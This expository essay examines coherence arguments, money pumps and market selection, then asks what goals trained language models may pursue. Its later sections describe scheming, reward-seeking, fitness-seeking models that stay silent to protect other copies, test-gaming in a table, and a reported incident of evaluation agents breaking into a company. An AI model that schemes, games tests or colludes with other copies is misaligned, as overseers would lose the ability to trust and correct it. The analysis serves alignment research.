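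Natural selection hasn't given humanity a common goal either. It can even make everyone worse off, as it did in the game of cooperators and defectors. The biologist George Williams argued in 1966 that traits which seem to exist for the good of the species usually benefit individuals or their relatives. Selection between species is possible, but species arise and die out far more slowly than individuals do, so selection between individuals usually has the stronger effect when the two conflict.

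Anyone who wants a utility function for humanity therefore has to construct one. One could add up everyone's utilities, following Harsanyi, or multiply people's gains over what they would have without an agreement, as in John Nash's theory of bargaining. The choice of method matters even with two people and three policies. Suppose that having no agreement is worth 0 to both people, and that each person's favourite policy is worth 1 to them.

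| | Policy X | Policy Y | Policy Z | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's utility | 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | X |
| Ben's utility | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 | Z |
| Sum, counting them equally | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.2 | Z |
| Sum, counting Ann double | 2.1 | 1.6 | 1.4 | X |
| Product | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.20 | Y |

Ann's and Ben's choices between gambles reveal only the gaps between each person's own utilities, so they can't show that Ann cares twice as much about the outcome and should count double. For this reason, Arrow thought that adding different people's utilities made no sense. Defenders of adding reply that people compare one another's feelings all the time, for instance when they decide which of two children needs a toy more. Such comparisons may sometimes be accurate, but they rely on evidence other than choices, and people disagree about them most when the stakes are political or religious.

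In 2004, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky made a more ambitious proposal, *coherent extrapolated volition*, as a goal for a very powerful AI. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. It would then act on those wishes where they agreed. Yudkowsky wanted to avoid imposing the programmers' values or making the moral mistakes of the present permanent. An AI built this way in the eighteenth century might have concluded that people of the time would reject slavery if they understood it better.

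It is uncertain how much people's wishes would converge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites evidence from List and colleagues (2013) that discussion sometimes brings people's preferences closer to the pattern Black described, in which majority voting works. But people can agree that a dispute is about the size of the budget and still want different budgets. The result could also depend on how the AI extrapolates. If a person would end up with different values after hearing the same arguments in a different order, the AI's designers would have to choose an order or a way of averaging over the possible orders.

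Extrapolation doesn't remove the need for weights either. Yudkowsky suggested that a strong, clear wish of 10 percent of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused wish of 60 percent. To apply this, the AI would need to compare the strength of different people's wishes, which the table's first two rows leave open. Acting only on unanimous wishes would avoid the comparison, but then humanity, like Wentworth's committee, would keep the status quo whenever anyone objected to a change.

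The designers would also have to decide whose wishes count. If only living people count, the objective could change as older people die and about 130 million babies are born each year. If future people count too, some of the choices the objective is supposed to guide will determine who those people are.

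## Do exploitation and competition force a system to be consistent?

Worms, shoppers and company boards sometimes make choices that no single ranking of the options can explain. Some economists and AI researchers have argued that such inconsistency cannot last, because an inconsistent system loses money, energy or time to consistent ones. It would then either die out or notice its losses and correct itself, and the systems that remained would maximise a utility function.

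### The money pump

*Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) opens with an academic who is offered three contracts: full professor on $5,000 (A), associate professor on $5,500 (B) or assistant professor on $6,000 (C). She prefers A to B and B to C, because each preferred contract offers more prestige for slightly less money. But she prefers C to A, because C pays a lot more. Suppose she holds contract A and will pay the dean $1 for any swap she considers an improvement.

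| Swap | Contract she now holds | Total paid |
|---|---|---|
| A for C | C | $1 |
| C for B | B | $2 |
| B for A | A | $3 |

She ends up with the contract she started with and is $3 poorer, and the dean can start again. Philosophers call this a *money pump*. People can also lose money this way without a swindler. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky gives the example of someone who, in each of three cities, would rather be in the next one, and so spends all day paying for taxis.

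The dean can exploit the academic only if he knows her preferences, can offer all three contracts and has no rivals. If another dean offered the same swaps for 50 cents, she would go to him, and a third might charge 10 cents. David Laibson and Leeat Yariv argued in a 2007 working paper that perfect competition between sellers protects consumers with many kinds of inconsistent preferences in this way.

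Her preferences must also stay the same while she loses money. Experimenters have tested this with preference reversals, in which people choose the safer of two bets but price the riskier one higher. An experimenter can sell such a person the riskier bet for $5, swap it for the safer one, and buy the safer one back for $4, using her own prices each time. Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and John O'Brien (1985) found that such trades made the reversals smaller but not clearly rarer. When Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu (1990) repeated the trades with the same bets, the reversals almost disappeared within a few rounds. People can therefore learn from being exploited, at least when the losses are immediate and obvious.

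### Choosers who look ahead

An academic who knows that the dean will make exactly these three offers can avoid paying to return to her original contract. She can predict that she would accept the last swap, so accepting the second would leave her $3 poorer and back on contract A. She would rather stop at C, so she accepts only the first swap and has paid $1 for a contract that she prefers to her original one.

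Gustafsson accepts that people who look ahead avoid the standard pump, but he describes another that works on them. The dean again makes up to three offers, but now the negotiation ends as soon as she accepts one.

1. She can pay $1 and keep contract A.
2. If she refuses, she can have contract B.
3. If she refuses again, she can have contract C. If she refuses this too, she keeps contract A for nothing.

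At the third offer she would take C, because she prefers it to A. So at the second offer she would be choosing between B and C, and would take B. At the first, she is choosing between paying $1 for A and ending up with B, so she pays. She could have kept A for free by refusing all three offers, but she correctly predicts that she wouldn't refuse them all.

An agent with circular preferences could try to avoid losing money by resolving at the start to refuse every offer. Gustafsson replies that when the third offer came, she would have to act against what she then preferred, which he considers irrational. She could instead change her preferences so that she no longer wanted C. But if she has to give up her circular preferences to avoid losing money, that supports the argument against them.

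Gustafsson's conclusion is about what rationality requires. He defends completeness, transitivity and independence with money pumps, but his argument for continuity uses only something close to a money pump. Someone who would never accept any risk of death for a small gain would pay the same penny to remove a 10 percent risk, a 1 percent risk or a one-in-a-billion risk. An exploiter could take her penny and give her almost nothing in return, but her risk of death would still fall slightly, so her loss isn't guaranteed.

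### From money pumps to AI

Steve Omohundro brought this reasoning into AI safety in 2007. He expected an AI that could rewrite its own program to find and remove the inconsistencies that wasted its resources. In Yudkowsky's 2015 version, the AI need not rewrite itself. If its developers or any other process has optimised it strongly enough, people should not be able to find inconsistencies they could exploit, so it would look to us like a maximiser of expected utility.

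Researchers call these *coherence arguments*, and often conclude from them that advanced AI will pursue goals in the world, gather resources and resist being switched off. Rohin Shah objected to this inference in 2018. He imagined a robot that does nothing but twitch. The robot maximises a utility function over whole histories, since one can construct such a function for any behaviour. Nobody can exploit the robot, because it doesn't trade. So an agent can be perfectly consistent and have no goal in the ordinary sense.

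Gustafsson would restrict which utility functions count by treating two outcomes as different only if a rational person could care about the difference. This rules out a preference for "contract A, having refused twice" over "contract A". But we can't infer what an AI will care about from a rule about what it is rational to care about.

A defender of the coherence arguments can instead add a premise about training. Developers usually reward an AI for results, such as a program that runs, so training will tend to weaken any habit of repeating actions without making progress. This is a good reason to expect some goal-directed behaviour, but it comes from facts about how people build AI. Shah accepts that there may be such reasons, and denies only that a theorem about consistency can replace them. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, disagrees with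 him, arguing that the coherence arguments still imply a pressure towards goal-directedness, even if they don't prove that any particular system will have it.

### Preferences with gaps

*There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley, 2023) disputes an earlier step. Writers on AI had often cited theorems to claim that an agent that does not maximise expected utility will pursue *dominated strategies*. A strategy is dominated if another available one is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. Elliott Thornley checked the theorems they cited and found none with this conclusion. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is about which preferences a utility function can represent, and does not deal with losses. The "Dutch book" theorems do deal with losses, but they are about beliefs. For example, someone who thinks rain and no rain each have a 60 percent chance might pay 60 cents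 for each of two tickets, one paying $1 if it rains and the other $1 if it doesn't, and so spend $1.20 to get $1. The complete class theorem is about dominated strategies, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

Thornley thinks an advanced AI may not meet the assumption of completeness. In his example, a woman can have a Fabergé egg or her long-lost wedding album, and doesn't prefer either to the other. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer the egg and the dollar to the album. If she still has no preference after the dollar is added, she has a *preferential gap*, and no utility function can represent her preferences.

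A trader might try to exploit the gap. The woman has the egg, and he offers her the album for it. Then he offers to return the egg for the album plus $1. She doesn't prefer what she already has in either case, so she might accept both offers and lose a dollar. She can avoid this by following Thornley's rule of never choosing an option worse than one she has already turned down. She turned down the egg when she took the album, so she refuses the second trade and keeps the album.

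Following the rule never requires her to act against her preferences, as long as they are transitive, she knows what offers are coming and she can look ahead. To require this at her second choice, the rule would have to exclude an option for being worse than the egg and leave her with one she liked even less. By transitivity, both options would then be worse than the egg, and she would have foreseen this and kept the egg.

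Yudkowsky replied that a trader could finish a money pump by swapping two goods an agent can't compare in whichever direction helped him, because she would have no reason to object, but Thornley's rule gives her one. Thornley gave a similar answer to Wentworth and Lorell, who had argued that a committee with vetoes gains by completing its preferences. Their committee does badly because it blocks any swap that makes a member worse off, and an agent with incomplete preferences can follow a different rule.

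Gustafsson has a more elaborate pump that defeats ordinary caution. The woman again starts with the egg, and any acceptance ends the negotiation.

1. She can keep the egg and pay $1.
2. If she refuses, she can keep the egg and pay $2.
3. If she refuses again, she can have the album for nothing.
4. If she refuses that, she chooses between the egg for nothing and the album less $1.

She might choose either option at step 4. If she refuses the album at step 3, she could therefore end up with the album less $1, and couldn't get anything she prefers to the album. So a cautious person takes the album at step 3. At step 2, she might then either pay $2 for the egg or wait for the album. If she refuses at step 1, she could end up paying an extra dollar for the egg, and couldn't get anything she prefers to the egg less $1. So she pays $1 at step 1 for an egg she could have kept for free.

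Thornley's rule also protects her here. Once she has refused to pay $1, she won't pay $2, and once she has refused the album, she won't take the album less $1. So if she refuses the first offer, she can only end up with the album or the egg, and she pays nothing for either.

Gustafsson considers it irrational to be bound by options that are no longer available, so at step 4 it shouldn't matter that she could have had the whole album a moment ago. That would be a good objection if the question were what rationality requires, but Thornley is asking what an advanced AI will do, and an AI loses nothing by following the rule. Thornley adds that Gustafsson's money pumps for the other axioms also assume completeness, so if that assumption is false, they don't establish those axioms either.

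The rule makes choices depend on the past. The woman refuses the egg less $1 if she has just traded the egg for the album, but might take it if the album was a gift. An observer who ignored what she had turned down would find her unpredictable.

Training may remove gaps for a reason unrelated to exploitation. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) points out that developers generally make people choose between two answers without letting them say the answers are incomparable. People who have a gap must then pick arbitrarily, which can make their choices look like mistakes.

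### Is consistency worth the cost?

Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, asks whether the effort of building a capable AI would also make the AI impossible to exploit. He notes that successful organisations often remain exploitable. Many company boards decide by majority vote, although this can produce cyclic preferences, and a democracy may reverse its preferences when the government changes. Either the cycles do little damage or voting has benefits that outweigh that damage.

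Bales thinks the benefits of perfect consistency are smaller than they seem. A cycle in an agent's preferences does no harm if nobody exploits it. People can also exploit an AI in other ways, such as lying to it, threatening it or knowing more about the stock market than it does, and these work just as well on a perfect maximiser of expected utility.

The drawbacks of removing circular preferences may outweigh the benefits. The effort could instead go into teaching the AI about finance. Choosing consistently in every situation, down to fine details, also requires more computation than any realistic system could perform, though an AI might approximate it or be consistent only in the situations it meets most often. An AI with circular preferences might also not want a consistent successor. If it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, a consistent successor must lack one of these preferences. The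 successor might then pay to swap C for A, even though the original AI prefers C.

Bales concludes that the pressure to avoid exploitation probably moves AI systems *closer* to maximising expected utility, especially where exploitation is likely. He is less sceptical than Thornley about completeness because he needs a model only to predict an AI's behaviour, not to describe how it decides.

Early evidence from language models fits a pressure towards consistency but doesn't show where it comes from. The evidence comes from three studies cited in *Revealed Rationality* (2026). Tak and colleagues (2026) found that models often violated the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms but complied far better when they reasoned more before answering. Chadwick and colleagues (2025) observed that inconsistent models are open to Dutch books. An earlier study by Hagendorff and colleagues found that later generations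 of models departed less from rational choice than earlier ones. General improvements in reasoning could explain these results even if nobody had ever exploited a model.

### Do markets leave only profit maximisers?

Economists had a similar debate about firms decades earlier. In 1950, Armen Alchian argued that economists could predict what firms would do without assuming that firms know how to maximise profit. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they had picked at random, when only one road had petrol stations. An economist who knew which road that was could predict where travellers would still be driving the next day. If someone moved the stations to another road, the traffic would change even if no driver had learned anything.

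Alchian argued that a firm survives by making *some* profit, which may be far from the maximum. Luck can also be enough for a firm to survive. If 1,000 firms each make five 50-50 bets and go bankrupt if they lose any, about 31 will survive. Someone who studied only those 31 would see perfect records and might conclude that the firms were excellent forecasters.

In 1953, Milton Friedman argued that economists could treat surviving firms as maximising returns, whatever their managers were thinking, because firms that behaved very differently would probably not stay in business for long. He compared firms to the leaves on a tree, which grow as if each were trying to get as much sunlight as possible.

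Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter replied in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982) that firms mostly follow routines, and that competition can select only among the routines that firms have tried. A surviving routine may also be right only under the conditions in which it survived. Suppose a firm always charges 50 percent more than its costs. If every 1 percent rise in price loses it 3 percent of its sales, this is the most profitable price, and the firm looks like a maximiser. If customers become less sensitive, so that a 1 percent rise loses only 2 percent of sales, the most profitable price is twice the firm's costs, but the firm still adds only 50 percent.

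A rival that recalculated its price would then earn more. But there may be no such rival, and if there were, it would replace the first firm only if the calculation cost less than it brought in and the owners used the extra profit to expand. Conditions might also change again before it finished expanding. Friedman's argument therefore supports predictions about familiar conditions better than predictions about new ones, where a stable objective would be most useful.

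### Blume and Easley on survival in markets

In a 2006 paper, Lawrence Blume and David Easley studied which investors survive when they trade with one another for a very long time in *complete* markets, where people can bet on or insure against every possible event. If investors are equally patient and the economy's total resources stay within fixed limits, those with accurate beliefs survive and those with persistently less accurate beliefs lose almost everything, whatever their attitudes to risk.

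Suppose a fair coin decides every day which of two assets pays. Ann thinks heads has a 50 percent chance, and Ben thinks it has a 60 percent chance. They start with equal wealth, and each person's utility is the logarithm of their consumption. Ben therefore bets more on heads than Ann does. His wealth relative to Ann's is multiplied by 0.6 ÷ 0.5 = 1.2 after heads and by 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8 after tails. One head and one tail together multiply it by 0.96, so after 50 heads and 50 tails he has only 13 percent as much as she has.

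The general proof depends on how people spread their consumption over possible events. Each buys more consumption for the events they think likely, until the last dollar spent on any event brings the same expected benefit. For equally patient investors, this means that after any series of events

Ben's marginal utility ÷ Ann's marginal utility = constant × (Ann's probability for the series ÷ Ben's probability for it)

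Marginal utility is the benefit of consuming slightly more. Because Ann's beliefs are correct, the ratio on the right almost certainly grows without limit as the series gets longer. Ben's marginal utility must then grow without limit too, which happens only as his consumption shrinks towards zero. If both disliked risk more, they would bet less and Ben would still lose, but more slowly.

Patience can make up for inaccurate beliefs. If the coin is tossed once a year, Ben's error costs him about 2 percent a year relative to Ann. If he values next year's consumption at 98 percent of this year's and she values it at 95 percent, he saves enough to overtake her.

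Blume and Easley also showed that the result fails when markets are incomplete. Suppose Ann and Ben can only invest their savings in the same fund. Ben wrongly expects a disaster, so he saves 95 percent of his wealth each year, while Ann saves 90 percent. After 50 years without a disaster, he has about 15 times as much as she has. In a complete market, Ann could have sold him insurance against the disaster every year and kept the premiums, so his mistake would have cost him money.

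This theory shows that people with very different utility functions can survive side by side even in a complete market, where false beliefs lead to heavy losses. It doesn't show that markets eliminate people with inconsistent preferences, because all the investors in it maximise expected utility from the beginning.

### Which inconsistencies survive?

We can expect selection to remove an inconsistency when it often causes a loss, the loss falls on the system itself, and a variant without it exists that needs fewer extra resources than it saves. The clearest case is a system that repeatedly loses resources by cycling through the same choices in a familiar situation. But suppose an animal loses 3 units of energy to such a cycle once in every 1,000 choices, an average of 0.003 units per choice. If comparing its options more carefully would use 0.01 units each time, selection favours the animal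 that keeps the cycle. Even when consistency saves energy overall, the advantage may be too small to have an effect. In a population of 10,000 animals, chance matters more than selection for differences in fitness much smaller than about one in 10,000.

Cycles should therefore last longest in rare or entirely new situations, which may be why worms can have circular preferences among three pure laboratory smells. There is no selection pressure against gaps in preferences if the system follows a rule like Thornley's, or against choices that only look circular, like those of the forager whose food disappears at different times. Selection also does not reliably remove cycles from a group whose members compete, because a member may gain from an arrangement that harms the group.

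Even where selection removes cyclic preferences, it may not determine which objective the system has. With three options and no ties, there are eight possible patterns of pairwise preference, of which two are cycles and six are rankings. A money pump can exploit the two cycles, but it doesn't favour any of the six rankings over the others.

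## What follows for modelling the objectives of advanced AI?

Developers train a language model by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, so that its output scores better on a criterion they choose. Many writers compare this process with natural selection, treating the weights as genes and the criterion as fitness. On this comparison, a trained model may pursue something other than the criterion, as an organism may pursue something other than fitness.

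### Evolution as an analogy for training

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use the comparison between natural selection and AI training as a warning in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Selection favoured people who got enough calories and had children, yet it produced people who enjoy artificial sweeteners and use contraception. They expect something similar from training. Developers who reward helpfulness may get a model with proxy goals that matched helpfulness during training but diverge from it later, when the model can do things nobody anticipated.

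The example of humans is enough to show that a training criterion need not become the trained system's goal. It supports the stronger claim, that AI systems will very probably acquire goals their developers dislike, only if selection and training are alike in the relevant ways.

One difference between selection and training is that selection changes genes, which build a brain that then learns for decades, while training changes the weights that directly produce the model's behaviour. Selection never edits what a particular person has learned. The AI researcher Quintin Pope argued in essays from 2022 and 2023 that training therefore resembles a person's learning more than it resembles evolution. On his account, a child who tries ice cream learns to like it because her brain rewards sugar and fat, as anyone who knew her reward system would expect. She and her ancestors learned from different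 experiences, like two models trained on different data, so she is not carrying a goal learned in the ancestral world into the modern one. Her taste for ice cream therefore shows little about what a model will do if developers train it once and then use it in unfamiliar situations.

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner objected to the assumption that trained systems want reward. Training may strengthen computations that never aim at reward, such as a circuit that makes a robot grab trash. This is a good objection to treating reward-seeking as the default, but proxy goals remain a worry because what a system comes to value may still differ from what its developers intended.

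Selection and training also differ in how much feedback each step provides. The number of chicks a bird raises reflects its whole life, including luck, and does not show which of its genes helped. A model learning to predict text gets a correction for every token (a word or part of a word), and the training algorithm calculates for each weight whether a small increase or decrease would have improved the prediction. Reinforcement learning is closer to selection. If a model writes 10,000 tokens to solve a problem and the only feedback is "pass" or "fail", the result carries at most one bit of information and doesn't show which tokens mattered. More detailed feedback makes it easier to remove habits that lower the score, but it can't distinguish between two goals that earn the same score.

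Developers choose what to reward, can inspect the results and can change the criterion halfway through, whereas nobody chose fitness as the criterion for natural selection. Their control helps, but they also face the problem that a model could aim at the selection criterion itself, which hardly any animal could do. As Pope pointed out, our ancestors had no concept of inclusive fitness, so selection could not favour people who aimed at it. Language models, however, learn from texts that discuss rewards, evaluations and how companies decide which models to release.

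The human example is good evidence that strong selection for one thing can produce a system that pursues another, but weak evidence about how often training will do this or which goals will result. Both depend on details that differ between evolution and training.

### What might a trained model be aiming at?

Suppose developers train a model to write programs and reward it when a program passes automatic tests. They want programs that work, but a few of the tests are faulty and reject correct programs. Several descriptions of the model's aims predict nearly the same behaviour in training but different behaviour elsewhere.

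| What the model aims at | When a test is faulty | In deployment, where nobody runs tests |
|---|---|---|
| The intended goal: working programs | Writes a working program and fails | Writes a working program |
| A proxy goal: passing tests | Writes whatever passes | May write easy tests of its own and pass them |
| Reward | Writes whatever passes | Depends on whether it thinks training might still be going on |
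| Influence in deployment | Writes whatever passes, unless this could get it replaced | Works well while developers could still replace it |
| Long-term power (scheming) | The same | Works well until it has a good chance of gaining power |
| Nothing in particular: a bundle of habits | Uses tricks that earned reward before | Works well on familiar tasks, unpredictably on strange ones |
| Nothing consistent | Varies between attempts | Varies between attempts |

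Mallen and Shlegeris arrange such possibilities along a causal chain. An action produces a program, which produces a test result, which produces a reward. The reward strengthens the computations behind the action, which gives them influence over the model's behaviour in deployment, when people use it for real work. That influence might bring long-term power. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* explains that computations can succeed in training by aiming at different links in this chain. Fitness-seekers aim at influence in deployment or the links just before it, and schemers aim at the links after it. A "kludge", or patchwork of habits, aims at things earlier in the chain, such as flattering users or copying the expected answer into the program.

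A model with the intended goal loses reward on the faulty tests, so training tends to push it away from that goal. Developers can reduce this pressure by *inoculation prompting*, which means instructing the model during training to exploit the tests. A model whose only goal is to follow instructions can then also earn full reward.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* gives a reason to expect fitness-seekers rather than schemers. A schemer has to remember that it is pursuing fitness only as a means to something else. If it never acts on this extra reasoning during training, nothing reinforces the reasoning, which may fade until only the pursuit of fitness is left. Fitness-seeking also has an advantage over a kludge, because a single goal applies in every context and is reinforced in more of them. But this advantage may be small, because a short goal like "do well in evaluations" doesn't specify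 how to sort a list, and a fitness-seeker still has to learn most of the skills that a kludge contains.

Fitness-seekers also differ among themselves. Some would want reward for the whole *episode*, meaning all the actions that share a reward. Others would care only about the *return* on the current action, which is the sum of the rewards from that step onwards, with later ones discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1:

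return at step t = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

If the discount factor γ is 0.9 and the only reward is 10 points two steps later, the return is 0.81 × 10 = 8.1. When the only reward comes at the end of an episode, both motivations favour the same actions in ordinary work. Redwood Research nevertheless thinks an AI that cares only about the current action might be less dangerous, because seizing power with a single action is nearly impossible. At the other extreme, *Are AIs more likely to pursue on episode or beyond episode* considers AIs that want reward for every model with the same weights.

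These differences matter when developers use one copy of an AI to check another copy's work. A reward-seeker should report misbehaviour it notices, because it earns reward for reporting and doesn't care what happens to the other copy. An influence-seeker might stay silent, since a report could lead the developers to withdraw both copies.

Redwood Research proposes "honest tests" to find reward-seekers. Developers truthfully tell an AI that it controls its own training inside an isolated computer system, then watch whether it sets its reward to the maximum. As with the offer of high reward for a harmful action, a reward-seeker should take the opportunity and an influence-seeker should not. The test fails if the AI does not believe the developers. It can also fail if developers train away the behaviour the test reveals, because this may produce a reward-seeker that distrusts such offers, or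 an influence-seeker that passes.

Any of these descriptions could become inaccurate. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* notes that the behavioural selection model leaves out how AIs might change their aims by reflecting on them. The paper also predicts that AIs will develop something like culture once they are consistent enough over long periods, and culture explains much of what people want.

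Real incidents rarely fit one row of the table. During a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. METR, which evaluates AI systems, judged in August 2026 that the agents seemed mainly motivated by understanding how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than by stealing the answers. Redwood Research describes the misalignment of current models as "still somewhat incoherent" but increasingly like fitness-seeking.

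### Fitting a utility function to a language model

Researchers can ask a model what it prefers and see whether one utility function fits the answers, rather than starting from how training works. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) did this with 23 language models and 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed each model two outcomes at a time and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They repeated the questions with the order swapped and recorded how often the model chose each outcome.

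They then gave every outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which allows for inconsistent answers. The predicted chance that the model chooses x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) ÷ √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below z. Suppose the parrot has an average utility of 1, a bicycle has 0, and both have a variance of 0.5. The model should then choose the parrot 84 percent of the time. If a piano has a utility of 2 and the same variance, the model should choose it over the parrot 84 percent of the time and over the bicycle 98 percent of the time. The function can therefore make a wrong prediction about a pair that the researchers did not use to fit it.

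The predictions became more accurate as models grew larger. Mazeika and colleagues also checked how often a model's preferences among three outcomes formed a cycle, which would happen a quarter of the time if the model answered at random with no ties. For the largest models, the rate was below 1 percent. Larger models came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its outcomes. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 percent of the time.

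The fitted functions had some disturbing features. GPT-4o's, for example, implied that about ten American lives were worth one Japanese life. Some models also favoured outcomes in which AIs similar to themselves reproduced. Mazeika and colleagues scored these outcomes by multiplying similarity by reproductive benefit, much as Hamilton's rule multiplies relatedness by benefit. This score measures a stated preference for copying AIs, not whether a model behaves as it does in training in order to be selected.

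The researchers could also predict the utilities from the models' internal activity, and this worked better in larger models. Like the activity of neurons that track a monkey's liking for juice, this activity could reflect an option's value without causing the choice.

The models' choices between outcomes had no consequences for them, so the experiment measured stated preferences. The format also affects what the answers can reveal. If a model always answers "A", swapping the order of the outcomes makes it look exactly indifferent. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) takes its title from this kind of problem. A model with a preferential gap, like the woman who could not rank the Fabergé egg against her wedding album, must still choose A or B. *Mind the Gap* (2026) therefore gave models two further answers, "equal preference" and "depends / cannot decide", when asking them to compare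 values such as privacy and security.

### Changing the question

Mazeika and colleagues found that the preferences persisted across changes in language, phrasing, capitalisation and option labels, and when irrelevant text was added. Later studies tested larger changes.

*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models make the same choices in different tasks. Five models made more than 1.2 million choices between pairs of options, either while writing a text such as a news article, Reddit post, school essay or video script, or with no task at all. In one experiment, they compared 15 countries on six traits, such as how interesting their culture is. The models' choices differed significantly between tasks in 37 percent of pairwise comparisons, whereas chance alone would produce about 5 percent. The smallest model, Llama-3.1-8B, was the least sensitive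 to the task and Claude Sonnet 4.6 the most, so greater capability did not make choices more stable here.

In a second experiment, Trhlik and colleagues fitted utilities to 50 outcomes in each task. The broad order of the categories stayed the same, but rankings within them changed. Exchange rates, such as how many lives in one region equal one life in another, shifted by a median factor of 2.47.

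Both can be true because a small change in utility can produce a large change in the exchange rate. Mazeika and colleagues fitted curves of the form U(N) = a × ln(N) + b, where N is the number of lives. Suppose a is 1 for two countries, and b is 2.3 higher for Japan than for the United States. Ten American lives then have the same utility as one Japanese life, because ln(10) is about 2.3. If the gap falls to 1.4 on a different task, Japan still ranks higher, but the rate drops to about four. A fitted function can therefore show fairly well what a model ranks highest but give a poor estimate of how much of one thing it would give up for another.

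A defender of stable utility could say that the description of the options should include the task, just as it included the morning meeting for the coffee drinker. A model may be right to answer differently in a video script than in a school essay. But the utility function would then have to predict choices in a new task before being fitted to it.

Other results depend on what the researchers varied. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) gave models five wordings of each task. The results varied by 2.5 percent for decisions in described situations and by 9.3 percent for a questionnaire about values. The models' questionnaire answers in different languages correlated at 0.95 or above. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* put 18 dilemmas to eight models in two languages, and the probability of choosing an option moved by about 0.20 on average. Between two and six of each model's 18 choices reversed.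 These findings are compatible, because many answers can shift and still correlate highly if they keep roughly the same order.

A model may also have more than one ranking. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) has a model compare items such as jokes, in random order, under four versions of the instructions, two of which tell it to play a role such as a professional comedian. The paper proposes that several hidden rankings predict the model's choices better than one. This resembles the groups of worms or slime moulds whose members might have different fixed rankings, except that here all the rankings belong to one model.

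### Making the better option better still

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, looked for a kind of inconsistency that a fitted function can hide. A model that prefers A to B should also prefer an improved version of A to B. They took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues and wrote three weaker and three stronger versions of each. A series about a forest, for instance, might run from a vague promise to protect it to a permanent ban on logging. They discarded any series that another model, GPT-5.5, did not put in the intended order, which left 100.

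The test compared every version with the same 30 outcomes from neighbouring categories, 20 times each. A series passed if the model never chose a better version less often than a worse one. For example, a series with choice rates of 10, 20, 35, 50, 65, 75 and 90 percent, ordered from worst version to best, passes, but it would fail if the fifth rate were 48 percent, because that is lower than the fourth.

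| Model | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Letting models reason before answering raised the pass rate at every model size. The largest model was not the most consistent, and the smallest model with reasoning did better than the largest without it.

The test is strict because one small dip is enough to fail, but it is also lenient because a model that chooses all seven versions every time passes whether or not it distinguishes between them. The results still qualify the finding that large models produce hardly any cycles. Three outcomes picked at random usually differ a lot in value, which leaves few opportunities for inconsistent choices. Neighbouring versions of the same outcome differ only slightly, and a single utility function is much less reliable for such close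 comparisons.

### GARP tests on language models

Language models can also divide budgets between goods, as people did in the Dutch experiment. *Revealed Rationality* reviews a 2023 study in which Yiting Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 budgets for choices about risk, time, sharing and food. The model's average efficiency index was above 0.997 in all four areas, higher than people's in similar experiments.

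This is strong evidence of consistency on those budgets, but only weak evidence of a stable objective. The tests used two goods at a time and relatively few budgets, and a model that always spends half its money on each good would score 1, whatever the goods were. Consistency also depended on the instructions. In a 2025 study that *Revealed Rationality* also reviews, telling a model to act as a biotechnology expert or an economist substantially reduced its compliance with GARP. Tests of moral choices found differences between models.

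GPT-3.5 is now several generations old, so we can't assume its score applies to newer models. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that the results of such tests depend on the prompt, model, version and subject. It adds that GARP assumes a single agent with explicit budgets, while these experiments treat a prompt as the budget and the model's text as the purchase.

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) uses the probabilities that a model gives to each possible token. It treats independence of irrelevant alternatives and completeness as restrictions to test, because the model's architecture does not guarantee them. A language model's last step turns scores into probabilities so that deleting one token leaves the ratios between the others unchanged, which resembles independence of irrelevant alternatives. But if an experimenter adds a third option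 to the question, this changes the model's input, and the model may give the first two options different scores.

### Are smarter systems less coherent?

In 2023 the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein suggested that smarter systems are less like maximisers of one utility function, the opposite of what Mazeika and colleagues later reported. He asked five scientists to rank 60 organisms, people, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and six others to rank them by coherence. The smarter an organism, organisation or AI model seemed to the first group, the less coherent it tended to seem to the second.

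The coherence raters disagreed widely, and the question may have combined different properties. Raters were asked both how well a single utility function explains an entity's behaviour and how far the entity avoids undermining itself. A thermostat does well on both. A large company may pursue hundreds of aims and achieve most of them, even though no simple function describes its behaviour. Raters may also have found the plans of intelligent beings harder to recognise.

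Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced opinions with measurements of errors. They gave a model the same task at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts:

error = squared bias + variance
error-incoherence = variance ÷ error

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from one another. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. If the squared bias is 0.02 and the variance is 0.06, error-incoherence is 0.06 ÷ (0.02 + 0.06) = 0.75.

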